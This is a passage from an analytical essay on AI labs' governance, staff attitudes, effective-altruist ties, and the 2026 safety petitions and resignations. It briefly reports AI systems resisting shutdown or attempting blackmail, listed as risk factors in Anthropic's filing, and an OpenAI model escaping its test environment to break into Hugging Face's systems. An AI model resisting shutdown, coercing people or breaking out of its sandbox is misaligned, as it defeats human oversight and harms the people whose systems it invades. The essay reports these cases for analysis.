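Anthropic's filings also describe an unusual company. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic tells investors that it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The risk factors it lists include AI models that resist being shut down or attempt something like blackmail. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, remarks that this would once have worked as a joke in a science fiction story. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan centers on having AI improve its own successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

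No ordinary software company has such a plan, but a company could pursue a plan to build more powerful AI with great conviction and very little caution. Evidence that a lab acts on a sense of mission is therefore not enough to show that it acts out of fear of AI. French-Owen also found a sense of mission at OpenAI, and the part he admired most was that anyone could use its best models, even without logging in. Someone worried about extinction might find that alarming.

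The workforce still matters, partly because leaders don't make most of the decisions. French-Owen writes that at OpenAI, whichever team planned to do the work usually decided how to do it. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four versions of Codex existed before the company chose to launch one. Executives were very visible on Slack, but they can't examine every choice about what to test or how soon to ship. Amodei has admitted as much about Anthropic. When no leader reviews a choice, employees will often follow the habits they learned at Meta or Google.

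Anthropic is also giving its employees some formal power by issuing them a special class of shares with votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Unlike the trust's members, the employees stand to gain from a higher share price. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's spending on stock for its staff rose by $1.9 billion, almost four times the increase in its spending on cash pay. If the founders and the trust disagree about a risky but profitable step, employees who joined the year before could cast the deciding votes.

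Employees can limit what a lab's owners do even without a vote. Hobart points out that a company consists of people, and that it is hard to make them do things they don't want to do. When most of the staff shared the founders' fears, this protected the mission, because an executive who dropped it would have faced a revolt. A more ordinary staff could instead resist decisions made for the mission's sake. A founder who stopped training new models for a year would have to persuade thousands of people to stay while their shares lost value, and many of them could find work at a competitor within weeks.

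## Whether safety-minded leaders belong to one social circle

People who describe the leaders of AI labs as one social circle usually have Daniela Amodei's family in mind. Her husband works on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, and her brother runs the company. Those who describe the leaders this way tend to conflate three claims: that the leaders know one another well, that this is why they share a fear of AI, and that these ties influence what the labs do.

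Evidence that safety-minded leaders know each other socially does little to show that they share beliefs or act together. People can live together and disagree about almost everything, or reach the same beliefs by reading the same books without ever meeting. A director who shares a friend's beliefs may still vote against the friend's project.

### The ties on record

Many of the ties involve Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and married Daniela Amodei. The fullest early source is Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), a page explaining a large grant. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported the later history for Fortune in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*. Carlsmith (2025) described his own move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

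| Kind of tie | Who | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a director; his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Marriage | Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky | Mathews and Goldman, February 2025 |
| Household | Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano lived in one house | Open Philanthropy, March 2017 |
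| Advice | Dario Amodei and Christiano advised Open Philanthropy while working at OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, March 2017 |
| Grant | Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI | Open Philanthropy, March 2017 |
| Board seat | Karnofsky was a director of OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 | Mathews and Goldman, February 2025 |
| Investment | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic | Mathews and Goldman, February 2025 |
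| Employment | Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 | Mathews and Goldman, February 2025 |
| Employment | Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic | Carlsmith, November 2025 |

Every row except the FTX investment involves Karnofsky, the funder he helped run, or one of the Amodeis. Altman, Hassabis and Musk don't appear. On this evidence, the circle is a family, some friends and a foundation, a much smaller group than "the leaders of the AI labs". Some of the difference may be due to uneven reporting, since reporters have examined few founders' home lives as closely as those of Anthropic's founders.

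Anthropic didn't announce Karnofsky's hiring. Fortune learned of it after he updated his LinkedIn profile, and a spokesperson confirmed that he was working on the responsible scaling policy and on planning for highly advanced AI. He reports to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, so neither his wife nor his brother-in-law, the chief executive, is his direct manager. The arrangement is still awkward, because such a policy is partly meant to set out when the chief executive should stop.

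Anthropic's early investors also came from a small circle. Three of them, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been among effective altruism's largest donors. FTX's tie to Anthropic ended after the exchange collapsed and its stake sold in 2024 for $884 million, which went toward repaying its customers. Karnofsky has written that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

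Some connections look suggestive but probably mean nothing. For instance, Dario Amodei once sat on a panel that reviewed proposals for a Future of Life Institute grant program. He was there as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the program. The institute's safety index now ranks Anthropic first, but there is no evidence that his panel work and the ranking are related.

### What the grant to OpenAI proves

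In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, with no shares in return. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed near the bottom of its page about the grant that Amodei and Christiano advised it and lived with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

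Those two sentences establish the first claim for these people, since the head of the funder knew staff at the recipient extremely well. Open Philanthropy counted this in the grant's favor, writing that "informal relationships" between the two staffs would help them communicate.

Personal ties don't prove that friendship was the reason for Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy wanted a close relationship with a company that was trying to build AI powerful enough to transform the world, was advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. It argued that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence events far more than any group that only studied the risks. Someone with no friends at OpenAI could have made that argument in 2017, and it has held up well.

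But the argument and the friendships weren't independent. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had judged which companies qualified largely on the views of its technical advisers, and two of those advisers were the OpenAI researchers in Karnofsky's house. Their advice may have been excellent, and Open Philanthropy also talked to several other organizations, including other AI labs, before it decided. But outsiders can't tell how it would have decided if the advisers had worked somewhere else. Nor can they tell whether it would have made the same offer to a lab where Karnofsky knew nobody, because DeepMind, the only other candidate, already belonged to Google and had little need for a charity's money.

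Showing that the tie changed OpenAI is no easier. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment, analysis of future policy problems, and good basic research. Open Philanthropy said it would later ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. Some critics cite the promotion of both Amodeis to vice president after the grant as evidence that it did. According to Hagey, however, Dario was promoted more than two years after the grant, as a result of his truce with Altman.

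Later events suggest that the circle had little control. Karnofsky was still on the board when OpenAI took Microsoft's first billion dollars, when it began selling access to GPT-3, and when his wife and brother-in-law left to start a competitor. He may have softened some decisions in ways nobody has described. But if these family ties had given the safety-minded group real power over OpenAI, its members would have had much less reason to leave. Karnofsky left the board well before it dismissed Altman in 2023.

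Examples like this are rare partly because Open Philanthropy stopped publishing them. Five months after the grant, it decided to generally stop disclosing relationships publicly and removed most of its old disclosures from its website. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* gives privacy as a reason, since some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on its staff and the people it funded. Its decision-makers still consider relationships before they approve a grant. That may be sensible for a foundation, but it means readers can't conclude that there was no relationship just because a grant page doesn't disclose one.

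### Who sits on the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have been the circle's most durable source of power. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose each new one, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They can easily keep choosing people they already know. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees, whose power over the board would grow over time.

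In early 2025 the trust had three members, all with some connection to effective altruism. Zach Robinson had the clearest connection, since he ran the Centre for Effective Altruism. Neil Buddy Shah ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative but had been a managing director at GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a health charity that GiveWell had supported for years. Her connection was the weakest, because she had worked in global health since before the movement existed, and charities don't generally adopt their funders' philosophies.

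By July 2026 only Shah was left of the three. Quartz (2026) listed him as chair of a trust whose other members were Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Ben Bernanke. Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and Anthropic gave his years at the National Security Council and the State Department as the reason for appointing him. Cuéllar is a former justice of California's Supreme Court and was president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace when he joined in January, according to Anthropic (2026). Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Fontaine, Cuéllar and Bernanke didn't meet in a group house in San Francisco, though they may well know one another from Washington.

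The trustees have also looked outside this social circle for directors. One of the directors they chose was Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and a critic who searched for signs that he cared much about existential risk found none.

Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that the trust is meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of these, only AI safety is hard to match to the current trustees. Mowshowitz, who fears that AI will kill everyone, concludes that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". From his point of view, the trust's growing distance from the circle is a loss, because a trustee who had spent ten years worrying about AI might notice a danger that a central banker would miss. The founders still hold most of the votes on general matters, so power at Anthropic has moved away from the wider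 movement much more than from the family.

### The 2025 argument about effective altruism

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei about effective altruism in 2025, she said she was no expert on it and didn't identify with "that terminology". Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had definitely met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism wasn't a theme of the organization. Wired pointed out that Amodei's husband had co-founded one of the movement's best-known funders and that Askell's former husband, the philosopher William MacAskill, was one of its originators.

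Effective altruists, including some who admired Anthropic, complained that the company was being evasive about its ties to their movement, which anyone could look up. They pointed out that Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give a tenth of one's income to effective charities, and that Askell was the 67th. Dario had also written a guest post for GiveWell's blog. The critics listed the trustees and early investors too. They weren't asking Anthropic to call itself an effective altruist company, but they wondered how candid it would be when more was at stake.

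Others thought the critics were unreasonable. They argued that the pledges were more than ten years old, from a time when the movement was tiny and meant something different to its members, and that many early signers had since drifted away. They also said that being married to an expert doesn't make someone an expert, and that the Wired article mentioned the movement's links to early investors, so anyone who read it through would have known about them.

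An Anthropic employee who joined the argument was probably closest to the truth. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did, and thought the movement influenced Anthropic far more than almost any other large company but far less than an actual effective altruist organization. They found the quotations misleading on their own and wouldn't have said them, but sympathized somewhat with anyone talking to a journalist who might be looking for the most damning line.

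Someone who knew Anthropic only from those two answers would badly underestimate how many of its people, and how much of its early money, came from effective altruism. People can sincerely leave a movement, and no one can check what Daniela Amodei privately calls herself. But after FTX collapsed, any company with customers also had reason to distance itself from effective altruism, because Bankman-Fried had been the movement's most famous donor. Asking leaders whether they are effective altruists will therefore undercount the ones who were shaped by the movement.

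Outsiders can err just as badly the other way. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, writes that Anthropic's newly rich employees are open effective altruists, "hiding in plain sight", or at least curious about the movement. It is hard to imagine an employee who could prove this wrong, since denying any connection could count as hiding and reading an article about malaria nets could count as curiosity.

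### Agreement among people who have never met

The second claim is that leaders share a fear of AI because they know one another. A serious alternative explanation is that they all passed through the same institutions, whether or not they became friends.

The journal First Monday published the most detailed academic version of this idea in 2024. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the researchers asked how the AI safety community develops and keeps itself going. They treat it as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. First they traced where effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety came from as ideas. Then they analyzed four settings in which the community forms and passes on its beliefs:

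- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

The researchers contend that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in these settings. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, and finds forums where people debate how to do the most good. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. By the end, the student would probably agree with Dario Amodei about a great deal without needing to have met him.

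Carlsmith's career also fits this description. He spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where his team wrote long reports on how soon powerful AI might arrive, how fast it might improve, how much it might change, and how badly it might go. Someone early on summed up the hypotheses as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Karnofsky brought much of this research together in a series of essays called "Most Important Century". Both men have since taken these ideas, which Open Philanthropy paid them to develop, to Anthropic. Karnofsky now works on its safety policy, and Carlsmith announced that he was joining to help design Claude's character and constitution.

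Carlsmith describes an effort to open the team's reasoning to outside scrutiny. The team wanted a thoughtful reader who distrusted Open Philanthropy's staff to be able to follow the reasoning, and then either accept it or show where it went wrong. He adds that they knew most readers would never engage in that much depth. The arguments were at least public, unlike those made in private conversation.

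There are two reasons to be careful with the First Monday study. Hendrix (2024) writes in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that it appeared in a special issue whose introduction argued that a few industrialists' power, wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish, so its readers were already suspicious of powerful groups. More importantly, the researchers studied this community in depth but not others, such as the "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present-day harms. Most specialist fields have forums, prizes and favorite forecasts. Without a comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually closed or just easier to see because so much of it happens on public websites.

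Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* gives some reason to think that the AI safety community is unusually insular. According to the piece, people worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. A chemistry student who picks up the field's assumptions will eventually face a reviewer from another department, whereas someone who learned about AI risk from forums could reach a senior job without ever having to convince anyone who started out unsympathetic.

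Even so, the community agrees less than its critics suppose. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI would arrive, how it might go wrong and what their community should do about it. Many gave the traditional answer that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. But the interviewers met more opposition to the standard views than they had expected, and concluded that the field is more split on important questions than an outsider might infer. The sample is too small to quantify the disagreement, but it shows that years of reading the same forums don't bring everyone to the same conclusion.

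### Leaders who came from somewhere else

OpenAI's founders are the clearest example of people who worried about AI but didn't belong to the circle. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it emphasized distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy disagreed because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement and considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned", but it still expected their starting assumptions to differ from its own.

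In early 2017, Open Philanthropy hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with "the risk-focused AI community", such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. This suggests that OpenAI's leadership and the risk community were then two groups with a few people in common. Altman endorsed the 2023 statement on extinction without having been Karnofsky's housemate, though whether he meant it is a separate question.

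Any small and valuable field has a dense web of ties. Mathews and Goldman's article reporting Karnofsky's hiring mentions another recent recruit, Niki Parmar. She was one of the Google researchers who in 2017 developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models. She then co-founded two AI companies, the second with Ashish Vaswani, who had also worked on the transformer. Amazon hired most of the first company's team, and Google invested in the second. Both companies are major investors in Anthropic. Parmar's connections are about as dense as Karnofsky's, and nobody takes them as proof that she shares an ideology with Amazon.

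If the guess in the Brookings commentary was right, and only about 100 people could build a state-of-the-art model, almost all of them were bound to have worked with, funded or hired one another. The small size of the field explains why Karnofsky knew everyone, but not why he ran a charity that funded a housemate's employer, sat on that employer's board, and married into the family that founded its main competitor. Researchers who write a paper together don't normally have that combination of ties.

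### The break in 2026

For most of Anthropic's history, people who worked on AI safety were among its closest allies. In 2026, a number of them publicly turned against it.

One of the quarrels was over a draft bill by Anthropic for regulating AI, which leaked in October. It was a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others, and it would have overridden a good deal of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. But he credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost and with a safety culture that he considers relatively strong, though still inadequate.

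Mowshowitz also gives the best explanation of why people with so much in common could fall out. In his account, if AI's dangers are difficult but can be solved with skill, hard work and sincere concern, then Anthropic looks good and its remaining faults are fixable, but if the problems are much harder than that, the situation looks grim whoever is in charge. Two old friends who share every value could disagree about which is true, because the question is how hard a technical problem is.

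The break was most visible at the protest on the day Anthropic listed on the stock market. The crowd demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones on their own. Recursive self-improvement is central to Anthropic's business plan. Steven Adler, who left OpenAI and then co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had tried to show that a lab could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially.

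This is hard to reconcile with a single circle that includes everyone in AI safety. If sharing forums and funders kept people loyal to one another, Adler would have complained in private, and the company would have heard about the bill's faults before it leaked. The break is more consistent with a much smaller circle. The people who turned against Anthropic were former employees, writers and campaigners, and nobody in the Amodei family or among the company's co-founders has publicly joined them.

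The community may also have sorted itself by what each person thought of Anthropic, much as OpenAI's staff did over Altman in 2020. Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic, while the researcher Jacob Coxon left and spoke at the protest. After a few years of such moves, the people inside will agree with one another more than they used to, and a visitor may attribute this to their friendships rather than to the sorting.

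Money now complicates the break. In 2017 a foundation from this community gave money to a lab. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (ABC News, 2026) reports that, now that Anthropic is listed, its founders and staff could give billions of dollars to the community. Many of them have pledged part of their shares to charity, and nonprofits are preparing to expand. During the 2025 argument, one effective altruist warned that groups hoping for this money might go easy on Anthropic, be too hard on OpenAI, or tilt their policy proposals in Anthropic's favor, perhaps without noticing.

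The critics of 2026 spoke up despite these ties, some of them presumably at a cost to their future funding. Their example shows that the ties don't keep everyone quiet, but not how many others had the same doubts and stayed silent to protect their funding.

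## Whether the worry about AI is confined to leaders or shared by staff

Jacob Coxon, who spoke at the protest on the day of Anthropic's listing, had been an ordinary researcher at the company, and several colleagues who still worked there had publicly agreed with him. In the three-part picture, however, researchers like him come for the interesting problems and the pay, and it is the founders who are afraid. Nobody has counted how many employees share that fear, and the people at Vendrov's lunch in 2022 couldn't agree on how common it was at their own table.

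People at the labs also worry about different things. An engineer may expect mass unemployment without thinking about extinction, and someone who fears extinction may still want the next model to come out on time.

### What researchers tell a journalist in private

Jasmine Sun, a journalist who covers San Francisco's AI scene, holds hour-long, off-the-record interviews with lab researchers about how they think AI will change the world. Some of the researchers are her friends or acquaintances, and others are strangers. She described what she had heard in *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a podcast recorded in June 2026 (80,000 Hours, 2026).

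Sun asked people what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone said that they had no idea, that it was a scary time and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics all gave this answer, as did people who disagreed with one another about AI. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" that mass job losses will come within the next few years, whatever happens after that.

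Many of these researchers keep building AI because they believe that cures for every disease and great material abundance would justify the harm along the way. Many also think, as the founders argue, that somebody will build superintelligence regardless and that they can do more good at the frontier. Others fear a "permanent underclass" and want to secure their families' future. In the three-part picture, the staff drawn by high pay are not worried about AI, but some of these researchers seem to want the money because they are worried.

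A smaller group doesn't mind whether humans stay in charge. At a conference workshop, one man told Sun that everyone else there was anxious about humanity's fate after AGI, but his bigger worry was "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Another man told her he was far more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun finds this alarming because it is hard to agree on safety policy with influential people who don't want humans in control. But she doesn't think the view is common inside the labs, and she describes both men only as influential in the AI world, so they may not work at a lab.

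Sun doesn't say how many people she interviewed, and researchers who agree to spend an hour discussing AI's effects on society may be more thoughtful about them than most. Still, her interviewees had little reason to please an employer, and they agreed about jobs but little else, which would be odd for a biased sample. Her evidence on fear of extinction is weaker. She reports that "doomer" has become one of Silicon Valley's lowest-status labels, so some people may play down that fear even in private.

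### A survey of 4,260 researchers

A survey could show how common these views are if enough lab staff answered it, but in the largest one so far, at least three-quarters of respondents work outside the labs.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London (UCL). The team listed people who had written AI papers posted to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and 7.6% responded. The team collected the answers in June and July 2024, so the opinions are older than the paper's date suggests. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation published the first results in *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

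The team sorted by hand 3,718 replies to the open question most relevant here, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 11% named malicious use, 10% misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. Only 3.4% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure for existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. Karanam thought researchers' concerns were far more immediate than the talk of extinction suggests.

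Among respondents, 87% said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9% said that the risks were greater. Four in ten disagreed that companies should develop AI as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025).

These figures provide very little information about frontier labs. The 23% of respondents outside universities and research organizations number fewer than 1,000 and include government employees and staff of any company that publishes AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how many worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and the number could be tiny.

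Lab staff are also probably more likely than this sample to think AGI is inevitable, since a company whose stated purpose is to build AGI presumably employs mostly people who think so. About half of the respondents held that view, and 5% of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, against 1% of those who disagreed. They were also more likely to want AI developed as fast as possible. Labs should therefore have a larger share of people who fear AI than this sample does, and also a larger share who want it developed quickly.

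The wording of the question also affects the result. The UCL team asked for a single greatest worry, and someone who thinks AI has a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone may still answer "misuse" because it is happening now. An earlier survey by the group AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent, and half said 5% or more. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, in Scientific American, reports that Thomas Dietterich, a leading researcher, refused to take part because he thought the questions assumed what they were meant to test. Both surveys' results can be accurate, since many researchers seem to consider extinction possible but worry more about something else.

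How much a person worries about AI may depend more on their specialty than on their seniority. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But safety researchers strongly disagreed that people generally overstate those risks, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. If lab staff are similar, the sharpest difference within a lab would be between its safety researchers and its other engineers, as the view that labs contain rival camps predicts.

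O'Donovan and colleagues also suggest that the people closest to a technology tend to be the least certain about it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes nearly the reverse at Anthropic. It sketches a typical data scientist there who watches AI improve all day, is sometimes spooked by it, and spends evenings and weekends with similar people discussing whether it will cure cancer or destroy humankind. Lab staff may know more because they use new models weeks before anyone else, but they also talk mostly to one another, which could make them surer than the evidence warrants.

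### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sam Altman called it the first safety incident he had felt physically, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). About a week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The petition asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

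Senior people signed the petition alongside junior ones. Fortune (2026) listed Dario Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People at those two companies were therefore hardly defying their employer by signing. Signing was closer to defiance at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg published his objections to this way of thinking on the same day. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and about 60 of his colleagues signed anyway.

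Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* put side by side nearly the same warning from a leader and a junior researcher. Pachocki wrote in an essay on Sunday 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later, Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

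Coxon's colleagues largely agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", and published a plan for carrying on. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) takes this to mean that the two had never disagreed about the facts.

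That seems mostly right, and it is hard to reconcile with the three-part picture. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so he belonged to the group that supposedly finds the work too interesting to worry about. His estimate of the danger was apparently close to the chief executive's. The two disagreed about whether it was better for Anthropic to keep going, and their answers depend partly on whether they expected the company to behave better than its rivals.

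David Robinson's complaint against OpenAI, a month later, was more about how the company worked, and a person could accept all of it while thinking extinction very unlikely. Robinson had spent three and a half years there and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's constant sprint to the next launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the rigor of a nuclear power plant. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing a product, watching for problems and then fixing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures were getting larger, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).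 OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

The day before his essay appeared, Curi had reported that a small group of elite researchers was challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs. Some had openly criticized a political group that promotes AI, and Greg Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Researchers and other employees told her they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. A spokesperson said the company had a lot of internal debate, but that the technology's rapid progress drove its policy. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

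These researchers are among the best paid people in the industry, so a large salary doesn't stop someone from worrying. But Curi describes a "small cadre", and its members can speak freely because they are nearly irreplaceable. A less sought-after engineer with the same worries would risk much more by speaking.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined anyway

Staff who fear AI also have reasons to take the job and keep quiet about their fear. Carlsmith is unusual because he wrote at length about his reasons for joining Anthropic before he started there.

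Carlsmith thinks the technology that Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He believes that no company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow any of them to build superintelligence yet. He thinks the best available plan is either to get lucky or to have AIs that are less than superintelligent solve the alignment problem in time. He believes the only acceptable excuse for trying to build superintelligence is that somebody else would otherwise do it.

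He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the most useful thing he could do. The company wanted help with Claude's constitution, which suited his background in philosophy, and he hoped to learn how the decisions he had written about from a distance were made. He also thinks that a frontier company can do some good things that nobody else can, such as sharing convincing evidence of danger, and that Anthropic is more likely than most to do them. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. Even if the company did more harm than good overall, he doesn't think that would settle whether he should work there, because one person's work can still help.

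The most awkward objection Carlsmith takes seriously concerns his own job. If most of the risk comes from AIs that disobey their instructions, better instructions won't help much. He gives this some weight, but he expects the details of a constitution to matter in ways he can't yet predict. He also worries that the office could become an echo chamber and that owning shares could bias him. So he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave, and Anthropic agreed to let him publish on AI without its approval, except on his work there.

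These precautions depend on Carlsmith noticing if his judgement starts to slip, which an echo chamber would make difficult. One contributor to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Anthropic's conduct undercuts justifications like his. Carlsmith himself wishes he were more confident that the company would drop out of the race if that became the right thing to do.

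He also makes one of the few direct comparisons between Anthropic's leaders and its staff. His impression was that he, a newcomer from the AI safety community, was "substantially more worried" about AI escaping human control than the median person in either group. He was writing before his first day, but he already knew many people at the company. If he was right, Anthropic was not a calm company led by unusually fearful founders.

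### What letters and resignations leave out

Public protests are the easiest evidence to find, but they are a poor guide to what most employees think. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI's dangers. Eleven were from OpenAI, and those who still worked there withheld their names. The number of signatures on later letters depended heavily on what each letter asked for.

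| Company | Statement against superintelligence, October 2025 | Pacing petition, 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google | 5, all at Google DeepMind | 191 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |

The 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence, and no leader of these companies signed it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025). The 2026 figures come from akrolsmir (2026), a GitHub user who copied the list of *Pacing the Frontier* signers on the day the petition came out. The almost ninetyfold rise in signatures from Anthropic over nine months can't reflect an equal rise in fear. A request for tools that might someday slow AI down is much easier to sign than a ban, especially when the chief executive has signed it and the company supports it.

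Even so, the 533 signatories would be about a tenth of Anthropic's staff at September's headcount, and a larger share if the company was smaller in July. They signed within about a day, and more people signed afterward. Staff who didn't sign may have thought the petition too strong, too weak or pointless, and some may not have seen it.

The Decoder points out that the signers didn't all mean the same thing. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he had signed to help establish that everyone knew coordination might become necessary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Gao, who posts on LessWrong as leogao, thinks most of the staff don't share this alarm and see their job as just a job.

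Nearly a quarter of the petition's signers, 267 people, withheld their names even though two of the main employers had endorsed it. Staff with harsher opinions have more reason to keep them private. On 1 October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and said its investigation had confirmed the breach of policy. Joshua Achiam, who had left OpenAI in July, thought it should have explained what kind of information justified such a drastic step. The firings may have had nothing to do with anyone's opinions, but other employees couldn't easily tell.

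Resignations are even harder to interpret because each one has its own cause. *Why are AI leaders fleeing?* (2026) describes a series of public departures in February from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, announced hers in a *New York Times* essay accusing the company of repeating Facebook's mistakes, a very different concern from extinction.

凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports that after Robinson's essay, some readers proposed that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. They meant that it is easier for rich people to act on their conscience. This doesn't make Robinson wrong, and if it is true, it suggests that resignations undercount worried employees, because those without savings are more likely to stay.

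People who leave one lab often join another. In August 2024 Fortune named ten researchers who had left OpenAI, most of them from its work on AGI safety. Four of the names appear among Anthropic's signers in 2026, and a fifth, Schulman, signed while at Thinking Machines. The four who joined Anthropic probably made its staff more worried on average and OpenAI's less worried, without changing the number of worried people in the industry.

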